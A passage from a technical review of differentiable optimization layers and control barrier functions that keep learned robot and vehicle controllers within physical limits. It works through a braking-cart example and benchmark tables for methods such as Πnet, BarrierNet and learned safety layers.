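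A simpler argument works for projections. Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them farther apart, and by a classical theorem, any function with this property is differentiable almost everywhere. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument for its own layer.

Software therefore mostly ignores the problem. Some libraries replace the linear system with a least-squares version, which finds the values that come closest to satisfying the equations and so always has an answer. Grontas and colleagues run an iterative linear solver for a fixed number of steps and use the result without checking whether the matrix is invertible. They report that this is stable in practice. They also sketch how a recent generalization of the derivative could justify the formula at the corners, but leave the full proof to others. The least-squares version also helps when a designer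 accidentally lists the same limit twice, which makes the matrix singular even though the action's derivative is well defined.

### Differentiating the solver's steps

The older alternative is unrolling, in which the programmer writes the solver as a fixed number of differentiable steps and the software backpropagates through all of them as if each were a layer.

A very simple solver for the running example starts from $\lambda=0$, sets the action to $z-\lambda(1,1)$, and raises $\lambda$ by a quarter of the amount by which the action still exceeds the limit. The multiplier goes from 0 to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, on its way to 0.5. After three steps the action is $(1.5625,\,0.5625)$, and differentiating through the steps gives

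$$\begin{bmatrix}0.5625&-0.4375\\-0.4375&0.5625\end{bmatrix}$$

This is the exact derivative of the action after three solver steps, before the solver has converged. It maps the direction $(1,1)$ to $(0.125,\,0.125)$ instead of zero because the three-step action still moves slightly in that direction. Implicit differentiation gives the derivative of the converged solution, so its accuracy depends on whether the solver has actually converged.

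The main drawback of unrolling is its memory use. Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every solver step, so a solver that takes a thousand steps adds as much stored data as a thousand layers. Amos and Kolter add that solvers for constrained problems often include a projection, which may be difficult to unroll through.

*Alternating Differentiation for Optimization Layers* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2023) avoids the storage by updating the derivative alongside the solution. In the example, the derivative of $\lambda$ with respect to the raw sum $z_1+z_2$ goes 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 as $\lambda$ is updated. Each value depends only on the one before, so the program can discard the rest. The paper's method, Alt-Diff, applies this to a solver that alternates between three updates. The solver minimizes over the main variables with the constraints turned into penalty terms, clips the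 slack variables (the room under each limit) at zero, and then adjusts the multipliers. After each round, Alt-Diff differentiates the same three updates.

The largest matrix in Alt-Diff has one row per variable, whereas the KKT matrix also has a row for every constraint, so Alt-Diff saves a lot of computation on problems with many constraints. However, it carries a matrix of derivatives with a column for each number that needs a gradient, while OptNet's backward pass handles one vector.

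Sun and colleagues prove that the error in the derivative is at most a constant times the error in the solution, so stopping early does limited damage to the gradient. They timed solving and differentiating a dense quadratic program with 3,000 variables and 1,500 constraints at several tolerances (the error at which the solver may stop). Going from the loosest tolerance to the tightest made Alt-Diff about nine times slower but made little difference to the other two methods:

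| Tolerance | OptNet | cvxpylayers | Alt-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.58 s | 212.34 s | 1.18 s |
| 0.001 | 9.48 s | 212.86 s | 5.75 s |
| 0.00001 | 10.13 s | 213.08 s | 10.76 s |

So Alt-Diff is much faster for rough answers but no faster for precise ones. The tests also ran on a desktop processor, although OptNet's solver was built for a graphics card. Rough answers may sometimes be enough for training. In a task that schedules electricity generation for the next 24 hours, the training loss was almost the same for tolerances from 0.1 to 0.001.

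### From quadratic programs to convex programs

A quadratic program cannot exactly express a limit on a drone's total thrust, because that is a limit on the length of the thrust vector. In 2019 Akshay Agrawal and colleagues released cvxpylayers, a Python library (the third column in the table above) that makes a much larger class of convex problems differentiable. The user writes the problem in a notation close to ordinary mathematics and marks some of its symbols as parameters, whose values the network supplies.

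The library first translates the problem into a standard form called a cone program:

$$\min_x\; c^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax+s=b,\;\; s\in\mathcal{K}$$

$\mathcal{K}$ is a convex cone, a convex set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points. If the cone is the set of non-negative vectors, the constraints are ordinary linear inequalities. The second-order cone expresses limits on a vector's length, such as the drone's limit. After a general solver finds $x$, the library translates it back into the user's variables.

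*Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (Tao, Tong and Tan, 2026) describes the result as an affine–solver–affine form, where "affine" means linear plus a constant. The translations before and after the solver are matrix multiplications, which are easy to differentiate. Only the solver step needs implicit differentiation, which involves a large matrix. Katyal explains that the method avoids building this matrix by using an iterative least-squares routine that only multiplies it by vectors, so it can handle problems with millions of variables.

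Restrictions on how the user writes the problem guarantee that it is convex and that its translations are affine. First, the problem has to follow the rules of disciplined convex programming. The software has a library of basic functions with known curvature and accepts only combinations that it can prove convex. It rejects a requirement to stay at least one metre from an obstacle, because the allowed positions don't form a convex set. It also rejects $\sqrt{1+x^2}\le 3$, which is convex, because the square root of a convex function need not be convex. The user has to write this constraint as a limit on the length of the vector $(1,x)$.

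The second restriction is that the cone program's data must be affine in the parameters. The power cap on two motors satisfies this because the joint speeds are parameters that multiply the torques. If the available power is voltage times current and both are parameters, their product isn't affine and the library rejects the problem. Multiplying them in an earlier layer and passing in the power as one parameter avoids this.

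This generality makes cvxpylayers slower. In the table above, it took more than twenty times as long as OptNet at every tolerance. Tao and colleagues report that version 1.0 of the library can run its solver on graphics processors, but none of the timings in this section reflect this.

### Πnet

Grontas and colleagues instead built a layer that solves only projection problems. It iterates between projections onto two overlapping sets, which they construct by adding extra variables. For the constraint $a_1+a_2\le2$, they introduce $t=a_1+a_2$. The first set, $\mathcal{A}$, is the plane of points $(a_1,a_2,t)$ that satisfy this equation, and the second, $\mathcal{B}$, is the box where $t\le2$. Projecting onto the plane takes a matrix multiplication, and projecting onto the box takes clipping. The same method works for any number of linear limits, with one extra variable for each, and for limits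 on a vector's length.

The layer then runs the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, a form of operator splitting, which means solving a hard problem by alternating between easy parts of it. The algorithm keeps a running vector $s$ and repeats three steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
p&=\Pi_{\mathcal{A}}(s)\\
r&=\Pi_{\mathcal{B}}(w)\\
s&\leftarrow s+\omega\,(r-p)
\end{aligned}$$

$\Pi$ is the projection onto the set in its subscript. The vector $w$ equals $2p-s$, except that its action components are a weighted average of $2p-s$ and the raw output $z$, $(2p-s+2\sigma z)/(1+2\sigma)$. The constant $\sigma$ sets how heavily the raw output counts, and $\omega$, between 0 and 2, sets the step length. When $p$ and $r$ agree, the point lies in both sets, $s$ stops changing, and the action part of $p$ is the nearest allowed action. In practice the layer stops after a fixed number of rounds, 50 in the main large benchmark,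 so the inequalities hold only approximately.

For the backward pass, the layer treats the final $s$ as a fixed point, a value that another round would leave unchanged. If $\Phi$ stands for one full round, then $s=\Phi(s,z)$, and differentiating both sides gives

$$\Big(I-\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial s}\Big)ds=\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial z}\,dz$$

By default, an iterative solver runs 25 steps on the transposed system, and each step takes about as much computation as one forward round. The layer stores none of the earlier rounds. Grontas and colleagues compared the resulting gradients with estimates made by nudging the raw output and measuring the change. The difference shrank quickly with more backward steps.

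Their benchmark trains a network to output the solution of an optimization problem whose equality constraints change from case to case. The small version has 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and the large version has ten times as many of each. The baselines are a conventional solver for the whole task, a projection layer built from JAXopt (a library of differentiable solvers that runs on graphics processors), and DC3, an earlier method that corrects violations with a few gradient steps. These are the median times after training, for one problem and for a batch of 1,024:

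| Method | Small convex, one | Small convex, batch | Large non-convex, one | Large non-convex, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Πnet | 5.5 ms | 0.013 s | 6.3 ms | 0.28 s |
| JAXopt projection | 14.2 ms | 0.16 s | 58 ms | 19.4 s |
| DC3 | 3.3 ms | 0.003 s | 1.6 ms | 0.025 s |
| Conventional solver | 0.6 ms | 0.62 s | 10.2 s | about 3 hours |

DC3 is the fastest in most columns, but on the large problems it violated the constraints too much for its answers to be useful. Training was also much slower with the JAXopt layer and cvxpylayers than with Πnet. On the large problems, training with the JAXopt layer took about 14 hours, even though it made 12 passes through the data and Πnet made 50. On the small non-convex problems, 25 passes took about ten minutes with cvxpylayers and 28 seconds with Πnet on the same kind of processor, or 4 seconds with Πnet on a graphics card.

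The first column is probably the most relevant for a controller, because a robot in operation solves one small problem at a time. In that setting, an ordinary solver took about a ninth of Πnet's time, on a task that included the objective as well as the constraints. Πnet is faster on the large batches used in training.

The benchmarks are also favourable because the matrix of constraint coefficients never changes, so the layer can prepare the projection onto the plane once and reuse it. If the coefficients depend on the input, the layer has to repeat that preparation for every input, in time that grows with the cube of the problem's size. The power cap on the two motors has this problem, since its weights are the current joint speeds. The extra work is small for a handful of motors, but the timings for 1,000 variables don't apply when the coefficients change.

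The largest problems Grontas and colleagues tested involved planning 750 steps ahead for a single simulated vehicle, with about 9,000 variables and constraints. They show that the layer can be trained at this size but do not compare it with other methods on these problems.

One experiment tested whether training through the projection layer improves a network's answers. One network trained without the layer, using penalties for constraint violations, and had the layer attached only afterwards. Its answers were on average 2.2% worse than the optimum, compared with 0.2% for a network that trained through the layer for the same eight seconds. Longer training reduced the 0.2% gap to 0.07% but didn't reduce the 2.2% gap. The loss in this experiment was a known formula, though, while in reinforcement learning a critic has to estimate it.

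## How can a limit on each action keep a system safe over time?

The layers described so far enforce a given set of allowed actions. To enforce a limit on the state, such as staying clear of a wall, the designer first has to work out which actions to allow.

### Why limiting the distance is not enough

The braking cart can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Let $d$ be its distance from the wall, $v$ its speed towards the wall and $a$ its acceleration. Then $\dot d=-v$ and $\dot v=a$, where a dot means the rate of change over time. The cart must keep $d\ge 0$.

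A layer that looks only a tenth of a second ahead would act too late to stop the cart. Suppose it predicts the cart's position at that point and rejects any acceleration that would put the cart through the wall. At 10 m/s the cart covers a metre in that time, so the layer changes nothing until the wall is about a metre away. The cart needs ten metres to stop, so it hits the wall at more than 9 m/s.

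Limiting the rate at which $d$ shrinks doesn't help either, because $\dot d=-v$ doesn't contain the action. The layer needs a quantity that combines distance and speed. Stopping from speed $v$ takes $v^2/10$ metres, so

$$h(d,v)=d-\frac{v^2}{10}$$

is the room that would remain after an emergency stop. The states with $h\ge0$ form the safe set. Every state in it has $d\ge0$, so a cart that stays in this set also stays off the wall.

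### The barrier condition

A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. A control barrier function (CBF) reduces checking this to an inequality on the present action, which avoids predicting every possible future.

The method applies to control-affine dynamics, in which the action enters linearly:

$$\dot s=f(s)+g(s)\,a$$

Here $f$ describes how the state drifts without any action, and $g$ how the action changes that. Both can be nonlinear in the state. For the cart, $f=(-v,0)$ and $g=(0,1)$. By the chain rule, the rate of change of $h$ is $\nabla h^\top f+\nabla h^\top g\,a$. Ames and colleagues call $h$ a control barrier function if, in every state of the safe set (and possibly some way beyond it), at least one permitted action satisfies

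$$\nabla h(s)^\top f(s)+\nabla h(s)^\top g(s)\,a\;\ge\;-\alpha\big(h(s)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The usual choice is multiplication by a positive constant, also written $\alpha$, which gives $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$. The margin $h$ may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left.

The proof for a constant $\alpha$ takes two lines. Multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

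$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\alpha t}h\big)=e^{\alpha t}\big(\dot h+\alpha h\big)\ge0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h(t)\ge e^{-\alpha t}h(0)$$

If $h$ starts at zero or above, it stays there. For a general $\alpha$, Ames and colleagues show this with Nagumo's theorem, by which a system that starts in the set where $h\ge0$ stays in it if $\dot h\ge0$ everywhere on the boundary, where $h=0$. The barrier condition guarantees $\dot h\ge0$ on the boundary because $\alpha(0)=0$.

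The proof also requires the action to vary smoothly enough with the state (technically, to be Lipschitz continuous), so that the equations of motion have a unique solution. For the cart, this matters in one state, when it is at rest touching the wall. There $v=0$ and $\dot h=0$ for any acceleration, so the condition permits driving forward. A controller that did so would have to jump there from full braking in neighbouring states. The theorem assumes there are no such jumps, so the designer has to make sure the controller has none.

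Earlier barrier methods required $\dot h\ge0$ throughout the safe set. For the cart, this would mean full braking whenever it moves, even a kilometre from the wall. Ames and colleagues relaxed the requirement in the interior and showed that if a closed, bounded safe set is forward invariant, $h$ satisfies the relaxed condition for some $\alpha$. But a designer who fixes $\alpha$ in advance can still rule out safe actions.

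### The limit for the braking cart

For the cart, $\dot h=-v-\tfrac{v}{5}a$. Setting this to at least $-\alpha h$ and solving for the acceleration of a moving cart gives

$$a\;\le\;-5+\frac{5\alpha h}{v}$$

At 15 metres and 10 m/s, $h$ is 5 metres. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the limit is $-2.5$ m/s², so the cart must brake at half strength or harder, whatever the network outputs. At $h=0$ the second term vanishes and the limit is $-5$ m/s², which equals the cart's full braking because we built the braking limit into $h$.

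The constant $\alpha$ sets how early the cart has to slow down. The table shows the largest allowed acceleration at 10 m/s, in m/s²:

| Distance from the wall | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | −3 | 5 | 45 |
| 20 m | −4 | 0 | 20 |
| 15 m | −4.5 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| 12 m | −4.8 | −4 | 0 |
| 10 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

With $\alpha=0.2$, the cart has to start braking 60 metres from the wall, which is safe but very slow. With $\alpha=5$, it can hold its speed until it is 12 metres away. The last row doesn't depend on $\alpha$. In theory, a large $\alpha$ improves performance without giving up safety, but it leaves less room for modelling errors and delays.

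### Choosing the action with a quadratic program

The barrier condition is a single linear constraint on the action, so any of the layers described earlier can enforce it. The standard choice is the CBF quadratic program. It returns the action nearest to the raw output $z$ that satisfies the condition and the actuator limits:

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal U}\;\lVert a-z\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad-\nabla h^\top g\,a\;\le\;\nabla h^\top f+\alpha(h)$$

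$\mathcal U$ is the set of actions that the actuators can deliver. Each further obstacle adds a barrier function and a row of constraints. The cart needs no search, because the solution is the smaller of $z$ and the limit above.

For the cruise control mentioned earlier, Ames and colleagues required a gap of at least 1.8 seconds. Their first barrier function $h$ was the distance to the car ahead minus 1.8 times the car's own speed, which doesn't account for the available braking force. It kept the gap, but the car accelerated and braked harder than typical comfort limits allow. They then derived two barrier functions that do, a simple one that is more cautious than necessary and a complicated one that, if rolling resistance is ignored, gives the largest possible safe set. For lane keeping they used a function of the same form as the cart's: the distance to the lane's edge minus the distance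 needed to stop drifting sideways.

### When the action takes effect only later

A stopping-distance formula is easy to find for a cart but not for most machines. Xiao and colleagues instead use high-order control barrier functions, which work with the original limit. The first step is to find the relative degree, which is the number of times one must differentiate the limit before the action appears. For the cart's distance it is two, because the action, acceleration, appears only in the second derivative.

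The designer then builds a chain of functions, each requiring the one before it to shrink no faster than in proportion to its size. For the cart, with constants $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\psi_0&=d\\
\psi_1&=\dot\psi_0+p_1\psi_0=-v+p_1d\\
\psi_2&=\dot\psi_1+p_2\psi_1=-a-(p_1+p_2)\,v+p_1p_2\,d
\end{aligned}$$

The layer enforces $\psi_2\ge0$, which limits the acceleration to at most $p_1p_2d-(p_1+p_2)v$. Applying the earlier proof twice shows that if $\psi_2\ge0$ at all times, $\psi_1$ never becomes negative, and neither does $d$. The cart must start with $\psi_0$ and $\psi_1$ nonnegative, so its initial speed can be at most $p_1d$. When the cart is at rest against the wall, the acceleration limit is zero, which closes the gap in the stopping-distance version.

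But nothing in this chain accounts for the strength of the brakes. With $p_1=p_2=1$, a cart 10 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s would have to brake at 10 m/s², twice what it can do. For a cart that never exceeds 10 m/s, setting $p_1=0.5$ keeps the required braking within 5 m/s², but the cart then has to be at least 20 metres from the wall at that speed, even though it could stop in 10. Ames and colleagues proposed a different construction for such cases, but noted that it may fail when the action is bounded. They left the design of barrier functions for bounded actions as an open question.

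### BarrierNet

A designer who sets these constants by hand has to find one compromise for every situation. BarrierNet, the layer of Xiao and colleagues, lets the network choose them. It is a quadratic program whose objective and barrier constants all come from the preceding layers, and training adjusts them through the implicit differentiation described earlier. For the cart, the limit becomes

$$a\;\le\;-5+\frac{5\,p(s)\,h}{v}$$

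where $p(s)$ is a positive number that the network computes from the current state. At $h=0$ it drops out. The network can therefore learn how early to slow down but cannot learn to skip the final braking, which is why the guarantee holds for any weights. Xiao and colleagues prove it for constants that are positive and vary smoothly with the network's input.

With a chain of two or more functions, the implementation departs slightly from the theorem. If $p_1$ changes over time, the derivative of $\psi_1$ contains an extra term, which the implementation sets to zero because the program treats $p_1$ as fixed during each time step. Suppose the distance to a limit is 2 metres and shrinking at 1 m/s. With $p_1=0.6$, $\psi_1$ is 0.2. If the network changes $p_1$ to 0.4 at the next step, $\psi_1$ becomes about $-0.2$, and the chain no longer starts from a valid state.

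They tested BarrierNet in three simulated tasks, training it each time to imitate a conventional controller:

- In a traffic merge, each car had to stay 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. Computing the best controls took 30 seconds with the conventional method and under 0.01 seconds with BarrierNet. Across ten trained models, ordinary networks sometimes broke the limit. BarrierNet also dipped slightly below 1.8 seconds when its training examples ran right along the limit, which the paper attributes to motion between time steps. When the examples kept a margin, it never did.
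- A wheeled robot learned from 100 trajectories to drive around an obstacle with a radius of 6 metres. The ordinary network hit the obstacle. A network with fixed barrier constants avoided it but took a wider path than its teacher, and BarrierNet stayed closer to the teacher's path. When the obstacle grew after training, both networks with barriers still avoided it.
- A robot moving in three dimensions avoided a box-like obstacle with rounded edges. BarrierNet reproduced the teacher's controls less accurately here, though its path stayed close.

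Xiao and colleagues report most of these results as plotted curves, which show that BarrierNet was less cautious than methods with fixed constants but not by how much. They also note that the number of constraints must be set before training, which is awkward on a road where the number of nearby cars changes.

### Training without a teacher

Training BarrierNet required a good controller to imitate. If the dynamics are known, one can instead simulate the policy and differentiate the result. *Opt-ODENet* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats the controlled system as a neural ordinary differential equation, which is a differential equation that contains a neural network. It computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time, which avoids storing every intermediate step.

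The training loss contains a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from its target. It penalizes every moment at which this function does not fall at least as fast as a chosen rate. Reaching the target is therefore a soft constraint, while the barrier condition in the quadratic program remains a hard one.

The test was a wheeled robot that had to reach a target past one obstacle. Its forward speed moves its centre immediately, but turning does so only with a delay. Miao and colleagues avoided the need for a high-order barrier by constraining a point slightly ahead of the robot, which swings sideways as soon as the robot turns. They varied how the barrier constant was set and whether the layer was present in training:

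| Setting | Mean error | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Constant fixed at 5 | 0.362 | no |
| Constant fixed at 10 | 0.254 | no |
| Constant learned (13.38) | 0.204 | no |
| Layer added only after training | 0.709 | no |
| No layer | 0.159 | yes |

The network trained with the layer had less than a third of the error of the one that had it added after training, presumably because the second network had learned a route through the obstacle and had no practice at going around it. The evidence that learning the constant helps is weaker, because the error falls steadily as the constant rises from 5 to 10 to 13.38. Another value picked by hand might have done as well. These results come from one simulated task, and the paper doesn't report how many runs each row is based on.

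### Removing the solver

In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) learn the barrier constant without solving a quadratic program at run time. Their layer, CAffNet-Lite, leaves an output unchanged if it satisfies every constraint. Otherwise, it computes candidates by moving the output onto the boundary of each constraint and onto the intersection of each group of $m$ boundaries, where $m$ is the number of action components. It discards the candidates that break any constraint and returns the remaining one nearest to the original output. They prove that at least one candidate satisfies every constraint if the feasible set isn't empty. Unlike *HardNet*'s formula, CAffNet-Lite works with more constraints than action components.

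In one experiment, a point robot must avoid three obstacles and stay within bounds on its position and velocity, which gives eleven constraints on a two-component action. Over five random seeds, neither the layer nor the quadratic programs broke a constraint. The measured departure from an unsafe reference controller's commands was 1,095 for a quadratic program with a constant of 0.1 and 379 with a constant of 10. With the learned constant, it averaged 226 (standard deviation 95). An ordinary network and *HardNet*, each trained with a penalty, broke constraints in about 3% of cases.

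The layer saved little time. With the constant set to 10, the tests took 11.3 seconds with the layer and 13.6 with the quadratic program. The advantage may disappear for larger problems, because the number of candidates grows quickly. A robot with six joints and twenty constraints would need 38,780 candidates at every step.

Picking the nearest candidate can also make the action jump when two of them are equally near, so the usual proof of invariance doesn't apply. Zhao and colleagues use Filippov's broader definition of a solution, which allows the system to follow any mixture of the neighbouring velocities at a jump. Because the barrier condition is linear in the action, a mixture of allowed actions is also allowed, and the system stays in the safe set.

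### Barrier layers in high dimensions

Most trainable barrier layers have controlled a single vehicle. Li, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* that such methods are usually limited to about 16 state dimensions. They trained a policy for 100 simulated quadcopters, with 1,200 state dimensions and 400 action dimensions. Training requires solving a quadratic program at every time step of every simulated flight and differentiating through each one.

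Their forward pass uses operator splitting, as Πnet does. Their backward pass takes less computation than Πnet's because it skips the linear solve and differentiates only the last round of the iteration. This method, called Jacobian-free backpropagation, gives an approximate gradient. For example, if each round replaces $s$ with $0.5s+z$, the iteration settles at $2z$. The true slope with respect to $z$ is 2, but differentiating only the last round gives 1. The approximation has the right sign but the wrong size, which is often good enough for gradient descent.

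Li and colleagues prove that the approximate gradient still leads downhill on average and that an idealized, continuous form of training converges. The proof assumes, among other things, that the constraints are independent in every state, so there can't be more constraints than action components.

With 30 quadcopters, the approximate method used 235 megabytes of graphics memory, compared with 4,028 for unrolling the solver, and training with cvxpylayers failed. With 100 quadcopters, both alternatives exceeded the 16 gigabytes available and only the approximate method finished. On smaller problems, the exact gradient often gave better results. For 50 simple vehicles, cvxpylayers reached a running cost of 75.9 and a final cost of 0.13, compared with 82.3 and 0.75 for the approximate method. The approximation is therefore mainly useful when exact methods don't fit in memory.

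### Invariant sets and predictive safety filters

Instead of using a barrier function, control engineers can compute the safe set directly, as a robust control invariant set. From any state in this set, at least one permitted action keeps the next state in the set for every disturbance within a stated range. Any permitted action that does this is safe, and the test doesn't use a constant $\alpha$.

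One way to compute the set is to start with all states that satisfy the limit, remove those from which no action leads to a remaining state, and repeat until nothing changes. For the cart, the first round removes the states in which it would go through the wall within one time step even under full braking. With time steps of 0.1 seconds and speeds up to 10 m/s, the computation finishes after about twenty rounds, again leaving the states with $d\ge v^2/10$. If the brakes might deliver anything between 4 and 5 m/s², the computation must use 4, and the stopping distance at 10 m/s grows from 10 to 12.5 metres.

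This test is less cautious than a barrier condition with a small constant. At 11 metres and 10 m/s, the cart may coast for one more step, because it will then be at exactly 10 metres and can still stop. The barrier condition with $\alpha=1$ already requires braking at 4.5 m/s². However, the set is hard to compute for larger systems. A grid with 100 values per state variable has 10,000 points for the cart but a trillion for a state with six variables. Polytopes and zonotopes, which Walter and colleagues use, need far less storage but can only approximate a set with curved edges.

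A predictive safety filter avoids computing the whole set of safe states. At each step it searches for a plan that respects every limit, ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still, and starts with an action as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. It applies that first action and then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it carries out the rest of the old one, so with an accurate model it always has a safe action to take.

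If the cart must end at rest, a one-second plan can handle speeds only up to 5 m/s, and higher speeds need longer plans. A predictive filter must choose an action for each moment of the plan, so at every step it solves a much larger problem than a barrier layer does. With nonlinear dynamics, the problem is also usually nonconvex. A designer could differentiate through this problem and use it as a layer, but training would take considerable computation.

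### Layers that guarantee stability

The same construction can guarantee that a system settles down, not just that it stays within limits. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, project the network's action onto the set of actions that make a Lyapunov function fall at a chosen rate, even under the worst disturbance allowed. Suppose a single number $s$ follows $\dot s=s+a+w$, where the disturbance $w$ can be as large as half of $s$, and the Lyapunov function is $s^2$. To make it fall at a rate of at least 2 per second, the action must be at most $-2.5s$ when $s$ is positive. This condition applies everywhere except at the target, whereas a barrier condition restricts the system mostly near the edge of the safe set. Before training, they use standard robust control methods to compute the Lyapunov function and a simple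 linear controller that achieves the required rate. That controller's action always belongs to the set, so the set is never empty. In simulations, their policies performed better on average than conventional robust controllers and stayed stable under worst-case disturbances that destabilized ordinary learned policies. The guarantee covers only disturbances within the assumed bound, and the method needs dynamics that are close enough to linear for the bound to hold.

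## What if the dynamics or the limits have to be learned?

The barrier condition contains formulas for the dynamics and the safe set, each of which takes one line for the braking cart. Nobody has a comparable formula for how the temperature in a particular data centre responds to its pumps, or for which postures of a walking robot lead to a fall. In such cases, designers have to learn the missing part from data, and the layer's guarantee depends on the accuracy of what they learned.

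### Learning how an action moves a safety signal

Dalal and colleagues learn as little as possible. They don't model the full dynamics, only the safety signals, which are the measured quantities that have to stay under a limit. If $c_i(s)$ is the value of signal $i$ in state $s$ and $s'$ is the next state, their model is

$$c_i(s')\approx c_i(s)+g_i(s)^\top a$$

A small neural network computes $g_i(s)$, which lists how much the signal rises per unit of each action component. The prediction can be nonlinear in the state but is linear in the action.

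Training minimizes the squared error of this prediction and needs only records of single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Any controller can have chosen the actions, so records from a plant that human operators have run for years can be used. For each task, the researchers recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions, ending an episode whenever the agent reached a limit. They then trained the model, for which ten hidden units were enough, once before reinforcement learning began.

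When they repeated a single random action throughout each episode, the model fitted its data more accurately, but the resulting layer protected the system less well. They conclude that the variety of the data matters more than the model's error on it.

With the model in place, the layer returns the action nearest to the raw output $z$ for which every predicted signal stays within its limit $C_i$. If at most one limit binds, the earlier formula for a single linear constraint gives the answer:

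$$\lambda_i=\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{c_i(s)+g_i^\top z-C_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\Big),\qquad a=z-\lambda_{k}\,g_{k}$$

where $k$ is the signal with the largest $\lambda_i$.

Suppose a server room is at 24 °C with a limit of 25 °C, and the two action components are extra cooling and extra computing load. The model gives $g=(-1,\,2)$, and the policy proposes $(0.5,\,1)$. The predicted temperature is $24-0.5+2=25.5$, so $\lambda=0.5/5=0.1$, and the layer returns $(0.6,\,0.8)$, for which the model predicts 25 °C. But if the cooling is weaker than the model assumes and the true coefficients are $(-0.8,\,2)$, the room reaches 25.12 °C, which is over the limit.

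Dalal and colleagues assume that only one limit is active at a time. They argue that an agent among obstacles is usually close to only one of them, and they report that corners caused no trouble in their tasks. If two limits are active at once, correcting the worse violation can break the other limit, as in the earlier example with two constraints. They suggest merging such limits, for instance by modelling the distance to the nearer of two walls as one signal, but they tried this only with two walls in their simplest task.

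### Four simulated tasks

Their tests used two kinds of agent. A ball chases a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds, and a spaceship has to reach a fixed target, for which it earns 1,000 points. The episode ends if either one leaves its safe region. To leave room for manoeuvre, the researchers gave the layer a slightly tighter limit than the real one:

| Task | Action sets | Safe region | Margin |
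|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-1D | velocity | interval of length 1 | 0.1 |
| Ball-3D | velocity | cube of side 1 | 0.1 |
| Spaceship-Corridor | thrust | between two walls 1 apart | 0.05 |
| Spaceship-Arena | thrust | diamond with four walls | 0.05 |

They compared the layer with plain training and with reward shaping, which subtracts points whenever the agent comes too close to a wall. The penalty was 1 point for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship, and they tried six widths, from 0.08 to 0.23, for the zone near the walls where it applied.

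With the layer, the agent never broke a limit in any of the ten training runs on each task. Under reward shaping, a significant share of episodes ended in violations at every width, and the best width varied between tasks with no visible pattern. The layer also sped up learning. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned anything useful, because the others kept hitting walls before they found the target. This is partly due to the design of the tasks, in which a crash ends the episode and reward comes only at the goal.

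### Where the safety layer fails

The linear model has no term for what the system does by itself, so it predicts that the signal will stay where it is when the action is zero. This is wrong for anything with momentum.

For the braking cart with a time step of 0.1 seconds, random accelerations average out to zero, so the model learns only the direct effect of an acceleration on the distance, which is 5 millimetres per step for each m/s². The layer therefore allows any acceleration until the cart crosses the margin, and then requires full braking within a few centimetres. At 10 m/s the margin has to be about 11 metres, one for the step in which the cart crosses it and ten for stopping. The same margin also stops a cart moving at 1 m/s, which could halt in ten centimetres. So for this cart, the designer's choice of margin keeps it off the wall, and the learned model contributes little. Dalal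 and colleagues say that their method handles inertia only "given reasonable slack" in the limits.

Later tests on harder tasks were less favourable. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, compared the safety layer with their own method, ACS, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm with no protection. In Ant-Run, a four-legged robot has to stay under a speed limit. In Kuka-Reach, a robot arm has to press a button without hitting a cylinder that represents a person. In InMoov-Stretch, a humanoid with 53 joints has to reach for a fruit with a natural posture. The table shows the average safety cost per step after training, over 20 episodes:

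| Task | PPO | Safety layer | ACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.48 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Kuka-Reach | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.0032 |
| InMoov-Stretch | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.007 |

The layer greatly reduced violations of the speed limit and cut them by about half for the arm, but it did not reduce them for the humanoid, where its cost was higher than with no protection. Chen and colleagues blame the complexity of the cost functions. They were testing a rival to their own method, and the humanoid figures vary a lot between episodes, but the ordering makes sense because speed responds directly to forces, while a collision or an awkward posture results from a whole sequence of movements.

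### Adding a statistical error bound

When the model is inaccurate, a designer can estimate its error and leave room for it. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) starts from a rough model of the dynamics and learns the remaining error with a Gaussian process. This statistical method gives a best estimate $\mu(s)$ of the error in each state and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, which is small near recorded data and large far from it. The true error lies between $\mu-k\sigma$ and $\mu+k\sigma$ with a probability that depends on $k$, about 95% for $k=2$. The controller enforces the barrier condition for the worst error in this range.

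Suppose the cart is on a slope of unknown steepness that pushes it towards the wall. After some driving, the estimate of the push is 0.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2. The worst case for $k=2$ is 0.9, which leaves 4.1 m/s² of braking and increases the stopping distance at 10 m/s from 10 metres to 12.2. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 0.05, the distance falls to 11.4 metres. The safe set grows as the system collects data, without anyone choosing a margin by hand.

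The resulting guarantee is a probability, and it can be weaker than it looks because a 95% range applies to one state, while a run passes through thousands. If the risks of each step are simply added up, keeping the total at 5% over 1,000 steps means allowing each step a risk of 0.005%, which requires a much wider range. The range also depends on an assumption about how smoothly the error varies between recorded states. Finally, the method needs a usable model to start from, and Chen and colleagues object that one isn't always available.

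### Training a network to be a barrier function

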